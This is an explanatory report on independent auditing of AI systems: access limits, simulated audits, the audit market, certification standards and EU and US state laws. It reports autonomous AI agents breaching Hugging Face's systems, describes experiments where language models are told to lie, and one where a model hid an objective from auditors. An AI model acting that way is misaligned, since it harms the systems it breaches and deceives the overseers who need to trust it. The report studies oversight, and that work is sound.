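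Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and automatic monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour. They also suggest extra reviews triggered by new releases and serious incidents. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is better suited to governance than to model behaviour.

### How companies limit what auditors see

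When an audit is voluntary, the company can negotiate its terms. In 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. At eight hours a day each, the three researchers would have worked about 144 hours in total, not much more than the 120 hours that the firm Resaro spent testing one anti-money-laundering assistant in Singapore's pilot.

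Companies have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. Outsiders have used ordinary queries to infer how a model is built, extract parts of its training data and train rival models on its answers. Greater access could reveal more trade secrets. Training data and usage logs can also contain personal information about people who have not agreed to let an auditor read it. Access can create security risks too, because a detailed account of what a company's monitoring misses would help an attacker, and every extra copy of a model's weights is another that thieves could steal.

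Brundage and colleagues argue for audits partly because they accept that many details should remain secret. An independent expert can examine confidential evidence and publish only the conclusion, as financial auditors already do. Companies also show sensitive information to potential buyers and penetration testers under strict terms. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team come to its premises to see the most sensitive material, under a tight confidentiality agreement. It could then send the full report to its board and sometimes to regulators.

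They also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. This is a weaker safeguard, because the auditor would have to trust the summary, which would be hard if the company's own model had written it.

Protecting secrets is a better reason to limit what investigators publish than to limit what they can examine. Redacting a report keeps trade secrets from competitors. Restricting investigators to a fixed list of questions does little to protect secrets, since they can keep the answers to further questions just as confidential, but it prevents them from following up unexpected findings. OpenAI may have had a good security reason to keep outsiders from running the main model, but the researchers could not check the company's evidence by testing that model themselves.

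Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible arrangements. At one end, a few evaluators work inside the companies with extensive access, and at the other, many outside auditors have more independence but less access.

### What more access buys

Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit to find out how much access auditors need. For each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied its access to the model, the amount of data and the computing power. Access ranged from the model's final output, to the raw scores or probabilities behind that output, to the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate values between input and output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe, which are the values that training adjusts. They ran each combination 64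 times with different random choices.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries or transcripts | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
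| Measure of success | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |
| Gain from more access | 0.01 to 0.03 | About 0.19 | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, then very little |
| Gain from more data | 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | Little after about 100 queries | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 | Little | At most 0.035 |

For the fairness gap, a gain is a reduction in error, so a gain of 0.10 means the estimate was 10 percentage points closer to the truth.

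Each classifier used five inputs, including which of two groups the case belonged to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups. During training, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for a wide gap and penalised others for it, so that the gaps would vary widely. They measured each true gap on 10,000 separate cases.

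More queries and a larger probe helped much more than a view of the hidden layers. The reason lies in the definition:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Both averages come from the model's outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see, so the main difficulty is having too few outputs. Suppose a model approves half of each group and the auditor sends *n* queries, split equally between the groups. Chance then moves the measured difference by about 1/√n, which is 50 percentage points for 4 queries and 10 points for 100. The hidden layers show how the model reached those answers but do not add cases to the sample.

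A larger probe helped because it could learn more from the other classifiers about how to infer a gap from a few answers. That advantage matters less to an auditor who can send thousands of queries and compare the averages, as Gao and colleagues did in their hiring tests.

In the second task, the probe had to distinguish honest responses from false ones. A dishonest developer received a query and reported the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the false response hard to spot by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

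A probe given only the final prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With full access, the average AUROC was therefore about 0.69, so a typical probe would still rank a false response below an honest one about three times in ten.

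Access mattered so much here because it can help an auditor detect when a company runs its model on a different input. For example, an auditor might submit a loan applicant with an income of $30,000, whom a bank's credit model would refuse. The bank instead runs the model on a similar applicant with an income of $45,000 and reports "approved". From that answer alone, the auditor could detect the switch only by already knowing how the model treats the first applicant. But the values in the model's first layer are calculated directly from the applicant's details, so if the auditor can see them, they may fit an income of $45,000 better than one of $30,000.

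In a fairness audit, a developer who wanted to hide a gap between groups could switch a few of the model's answers. The auditor would then calculate a precise but false result from thousands of queries, and more data would only increase the auditor's confidence in it. An auditor who suspects manipulation therefore needs either some access to the model's internals or a way to run the model without the developer's involvement.

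In the experiment, the developer reported genuine internal values from the wrong input. A more determined developer might invent values to match the query. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer, but they did not test it. They also cite an experiment in which one team of auditors had a language model's weights and training data and another could only send it queries. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective.

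These two tasks used invented data and classifiers with fewer than 900 parameters each. The largest fairness probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited, and no auditor could build a probe larger than a frontier model. The fairness probes also learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew, while a real auditor usually has one model and no known gaps to learn from. The explanations for the two results should apply to larger models, because they depend on what a fairness gap is and on where a model stores information about its input, but the sizes of the gains may be very different.

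The third task, on lies, used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was asked to judge statements true or false and told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the statement and the reply, but not the instruction.

In this task, more transcripts could make up for much of the missing access to hidden layers, though on average not all of it. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer it was 0.98. An auditor would therefore lose little on this test if a company refused to reveal more than one layer.

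The value of access also depended on the model. The AUROC from the reply text alone was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for a Mistral model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for the Mistral model, which was the only one that kept gaining from deeper layers. A regulator who based an access rule on Gemma might give auditors of the Mistral model too little access.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model under pressure from a harmful request chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models did no better than guessing, and more access made the results worse. More training data also lowered the scores slightly on average, probably because the probes learned features peculiar to the kind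 of lie they trained on. An auditor with labelled examples of the relevant kind of lie may therefore learn more than an auditor with access to every layer.

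## Who sells audits, who buys them and who checks the auditors

Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, and the White House accord also calls for them, but neither sets up a body of qualified auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column for accountants in CPA Practice Advisor, says the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Many firms already sell AI audits, but they come from several older trades and work to different standards.

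### The sellers

| Seller | Typical product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and consulting firms | Reports on a company's controls, tests of applications | PwC's tests for two banks in Singapore's pilot |
| Certification bodies | Certificates for management systems | Aprio |
| Specialist bias auditors | Impact ratios for hiring tools | DCI Consulting in New York |
| Security firms | Red teaming and penetration tests | Gray Swan |
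| Law firms | Reviews of legal risk, such as fair lending | Relman Colfax's review of Upstart |
| Non-profit evaluators | Published tests of widely used products | Innovating for the Public Good's voting test |
| Public laboratories | Tests for a government | The UK AI Security Institute |

The categories overlap. For example, Aprio, an accounting firm, also gained the right to certify companies in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

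A seller's original trade affects what it looks for. An accountant usually takes a sample of records and checks whether staff followed a procedure. A security tester looks for a single way in, and a lawyer asks whether the company could defend its model in court. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in or know the field. The interviewees agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and risk-management experience, but not on how much of each. Few people have all three, so *Going pro?* suggests separate qualifications for different specialisms.

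### The buyers and their reasons

Many vendors buy audits to win customers. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had one of its own AI products certified under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. KPMG names the legal AI company Harvey among the other certificate holders. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lets certificate holders show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of suppliers, where potential customers can see it.

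Employers and banks buy audits mainly to meet legal requirements, such as New York's hiring law and the rules that bank examiners enforce. Government agencies can create demand through the conditions they set for contracts. California, for example, now requires AI vendors that want state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Insurers and investors use audits to estimate how much a faulty system could cost them.

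These motives produce different audits. A vendor wants a certificate that customers recognise. If customers cannot tell a demanding audit from an easy one, the demanding audit costs more without selling more software. A bank that expects an examiner to read its tests has more reason to pay for thorough ones. Groves and colleagues report that their interviewees expected both regulation and market forces to shape the profession, but note that governments in Britain and the United States have turned towards deregulation. The removal of disparate impact from the federal credit rule has already weakened one legal reason for American lenders to test.

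The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and puts their contribution to the economy in 2024 at about £1.01 billion. It projects that this will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, growth of about 30 per cent a year, if the country removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. The projection depends on adoption because companies that hold off on using AI have no AI systems to audit.

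Commercial forecasts are much higher. The European think tank interface repeats an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030. Britain produces roughly 3 per cent of the world's output. If it also had 3 per cent of the assurance market, the world market would have been about $40 billion in 2024 and would have to grow sevenfold in six years. If Britain's share is larger, as the government's hopes of leading the field suggest, the growth would have to be faster still. The figures may also not be comparable, since the $40 billion is based on value added and the $276 billion may be sales. Such forecasts are poor evidence of how many qualified auditors will exist.

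### What each product certifies

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The shop could buy any of four products.

| Product | What the assessor does | What the shop receives | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| System test | Sends the agent 1,000 requests, including attempts to get undeserved refunds | Error rates and a list of faults | When the shop orders another |
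| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Checks that the shop has assigned responsibility for the agent, assessed its risks and kept records | A certificate for the management system | Every three years, with yearly visits between |
| SOC 2 examination | Checks controls, such as who may change the agent's instructions | An accountant's report with an opinion | Usually every year |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Attacks the agent, and reviews its code, settings and logs | A certificate for the agent | Tests every quarter |

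An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can finish the audit without sending the agent a single message, so the certificate is weak evidence of how the agent behaves. It is more useful for judging whether the shop will keep managing its AI responsibly after the current agent is gone.

For an ISO certificate, ISO publishes the standard, a certification body audits the company, and a national accreditation body checks the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 sets specific requirements that accreditation bodies use to check certifiers of AI management systems, including requirements for their auditors' competence. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, so customers have reason to ask who accredited the certifier.

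Accountants carry out SOC 2 examinations under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a certain date, and a type 2 report covers whether they also worked over a period, often six to twelve months. To check that a manager approved every change to the refund agent's instructions, an accountant might examine 25 changes. If 5 per cent of changes had bypassed approval, the sample would still have a 28 per cent chance of containing none of them.

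A SOC 2 report also doesn't show whether the agent gives correct answers. According to *AI Accuracy*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, SOC reports focus on IT controls and cannot independently validate a model's accuracy or bias. Sensiba sells an alternative, the agreed-upon-procedures report, in which the accountant carries out specific checks the client has accepted and reports the findings. For example, the accountant might compare 500 of the agent's refunds with the shop's policy and report that 12 were wrong. The accountant gives no opinion on whether 12 is too many, so under the stricter definitions this is a test and not an audit.

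The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The security assessor Schellman says the standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. In its partnership with AIUC, Schellman collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Sensiba, which also sells AIUC-1 audits, says AIUC-1 is the only certification for agents that requires both a test with thousands of hostile prompts and an accredited auditor's review of the production code, settings and logs.

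If faults appear at random times and each test catches them all, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of six and a half weeks with quarterly tests, compared with 26 weeks with yearly tests. But if the shop updates the agent every week, customers will still use about a dozen versions between quarterly tests.

CFO Dive reports that KPMG's product went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even if each test had been an independent trial that resembled ordinary use, the product could still have a serious failure in up to about one case in 300. The true rate may be much lower because the tests were meant to be harder than ordinary use, but attackers will try things that the testers did not.

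AIUC-1 also lets the vendor choose the auditor and decide which agent to certify, and it does not define "AI agent". The shop could certify its refund agent and leave out a more powerful one that sets prices.

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates, so it has no separate accreditation body above it, unlike issuers of ISO certificates. It also sells insurance for AI agents. That could make it stricter, because certifying and insuring a dangerous agent could cost it money. It could also make AIUC more lenient if it earned more from certificates than it paid in claims. KPMG has joined the consortium that helps shape the standard. People who use AI agents know a good deal about how the agents fail, but a certified company also has reason to resist a test it might not pass.

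In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The combination could close a gap, because AIUC's tests show how one version of the refund agent behaves, and SOC 2 evidence about changes could show whether customers are using that version. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the offering is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, so it has no track record yet. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

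Sellers usually quote a price for each job, which makes the products hard to compare on cost. Testers' hours can be used for a rough estimate. Resaro spent about 120 hours testing one anti-money-laundering assistant in Singapore. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that comes to $24,000, or $96,000 a year if the client repeats the test every quarter. The client's staff time would be extra.

### A market created by law

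Since 2023, Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors examine, among other things, how a platform assesses and reduces the risks of its recommendation systems, which use machine learning to choose what people see.

The act limits who may audit a platform. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and must promise not to sell any in the following year. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the same auditor may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses its auditor. For the first round, published in late 2024, Google and Meta hired EY, TikTok hired KPMG, X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired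 Holistic AI, a specialist firm. The biggest contracts tended to go to large accounting firms that already had the staff to examine hundreds of controls.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that met 59 duties and failed one would get the same overall opinion as one that failed 30, so readers have to look at the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

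If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit and its response, though it may remove confidential information. Users can therefore read both sides of a dispute, which they cannot do with a confidential bank examination.

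The main weakness of these audits is that the act does not define how much a platform must do to reduce a "systemic risk", such as harm to public debate. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform gave users a way to report illegal content, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform did enough to reduce a systemic risk. Auditors may have to rely on benchmarks that the platform itself supplies. An Illinois audit against a developer's own safety framework has the same problem, but in Europe the regulator can reach its own view of compliance and fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

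### When the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor

The EU AI Act treats many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine as high-risk, and providers must show that these systems meet the act's requirements before selling them. Under the act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for systems listed by use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

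In Europe, the provider usually checks its own system. A company that sells a résumé-scoring model or a credit model assesses it internally, prepares the technical documents and declares that the model complies. A system that identifies people from biometric data needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Medical AI follows the rules for medical devices, which require a notified body for all but the lowest-risk software, so a sepsis model would normally need one.

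The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of these models describes situations that require independent assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the act.

### California and Virginia

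California has passed two laws about auditors themselves. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to buy an audit.

SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state recognise some auditors as independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set the application process, the qualifications and the grounds for revoking recognition, such as a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A recognised organisation may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but the fees cannot depend on the result. The organisation must report its methods and any relevant change in its funding to the agency and the legislature each year.

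A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never tested the behaviour that caused the harm.

AB 1405 sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition, which covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. A purely voluntary accuracy test would probably fall outside it. Auditors must also:

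- describe in each report what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access;
- keep the evidence for at least ten years;
- refuse to audit a system that they materially helped to design or run;
- keep anyone off the audit who had a significant role in the audited work as the client's employee in the past twelve months.

The requirement to report missing access would have helped in several earlier cases, such as the Singapore tests in which a client withheld its prompts. But the auditor gives the report only to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

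The legislature also weakened the bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred them from doing so for a year after the audit. The final law only forbids people to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply once their work on it ends.

Licensed accountants, unlike other auditors, can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the state board of accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicating the detailed independence rules accountants already have, but it also favours accounting firms over small technical firms that may know more about testing a model.

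Fees could add to that advantage. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year, though the final scheme may cost less. The final law allows the agency to set fees that cover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to raise $5 million a year, each would pay $50,000 a year. That might put a five-person bias auditor out of business, while a large accounting firm would hardly notice it.

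Virginia has moved more slowly. HB 797 originally proposed that a state technology agency license verification organisations, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead ordered a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. That is a sensible place to start, because a state cannot easily license organisations to verify AI risk without a way to measure it.

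### When the audited company pays

The arrangements differ in who controls the auditor and who suffers if the auditor misses a fault.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Who suffers from a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audit | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor (the public sees a summary) | Applicants |
| SOC 2 examination | The company under audit | The company under audit | The company, and customers who agree to keep it confidential | Customers, and people whose data they hold |
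| Digital Services Act audit | The platform | The platform | The platform and regulators (the public sees a redacted version) | Users |
| Bank examination | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator and the bank | Borrowers |

Except in bank examinations, the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. Tech Policy Press points out that many organisations that assess AI are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year, including $800,000 from one developer. A harsh report could cost it 40 per cent of its income. A large accounting firm can afford to lose one audit, but it may hope to sell the same client tax advice and consulting worth much more than the audit.

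Paid auditors still have a reason to be honest, because customers may stop trusting certificates from a firm that approves everything. But this incentive depends on people eventually learning that an audit was wrong. Investors often find out when a company with clean accounts collapses, whereas an applicant rejected by a biased model usually never learns of the bias.

Self-assessment is not obviously better. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, accepts that companies' internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones, but warns that self-evaluators may be more forgiving. It adds that a company may examine itself less rigorously if outsiders will see what it finds. Fear of such exposure also led fair lending teams to avoid tests that might reveal a disparity.

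The remedies proposed so far remove different parts of the conflict. Registration lets a state exclude auditors who break the rules, but the company still chooses among those who remain. Rotation, such as Europe's ten-year limit, means an auditor will eventually lose the client and so has less future business to protect. But ten years is a long time, and a new auditor needs months to understand a complicated system. Rotation also requires several competent firms, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If only three could do so and two already sold consulting to a developer, that developer would have no independent firm to replace the third when its term ended.

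Under a pooled fund, each developer would pay a fee, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and a public body would assign the auditors. An auditor's next contract would then depend on that body's opinion of its work, not the client's. Developers might object that they were paying for an auditor who did not understand their systems, and companies could still lobby the public body. Groves and colleagues note that in other fields a government sometimes appoints the auditor. Interface suggests that the EU and its member states use grants and competitions to build up assessors, and that they also expand government testing. Public money makes assessors less dependent on developers, but governments then have to compete with those developers for scarce experts.

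The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. Insurance works best for losses that are common enough to estimate and small enough to insure. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, a policy pays at most $100 million, and a thorough audit would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The audit would save society $5 million a year on average but save the insurer only $500,000. If the audit costs $1 million, the insurer has no financial reason to order it. An insurer also gains little by preventing harms that seldom lead to a claim, such as a biased rejection.

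People who support outside audits of frontier developers also disagree about who should set the standard. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, fathomai, an advocate of licensed verifiers, criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers hire their own auditors and that a federal body set only the audit method. Under Anthropic's plan, according to fathomai, the federal body would set the safety outcomes. A rule about method might require every auditor to make 10,000 attempts to extract instructions for a weapon, while a rule about outcomes would also limit how many attempts could succeed. Under the first rule, two developers could undergo equally careful audits and still release models with very different levels of danger.

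The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York's hiring law, whose scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A certificate could protect a company more than the public if the company used it in court or in advertising while the audit ignored the harm people suffered.

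### Checking the auditors' work

Most existing checks on auditors concern their qualifications, which do not establish whether a particular audit was any good. Certification usually means that a person has passed an examination, and accreditation that an official body has judged an organisation competent. Groves and colleagues' interviewees wanted both for AI auditors but disagreed about who should provide them, and they warned that certification alone might not raise the quality of audits.

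Financial auditing has a further check. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a selection of public company audits and checks whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the board's inspections found significantly fewer audits without enough evidence in 2025 than in 2024. These inspections make it possible to measure whether audits are improving. Nobody regularly inspects a sample of AI audits in this way, so outside researchers and state officials in New York had to find the hiring audits with random scores and impossible ratios themselves.

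California's register will rely mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But a company is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and people harmed by a faulty system will rarely see the audit report. The most useful complaints may come from the audit firms' employees. The law forbids registered auditors to punish employees who report a violation or to use contracts to stop them from reporting one.
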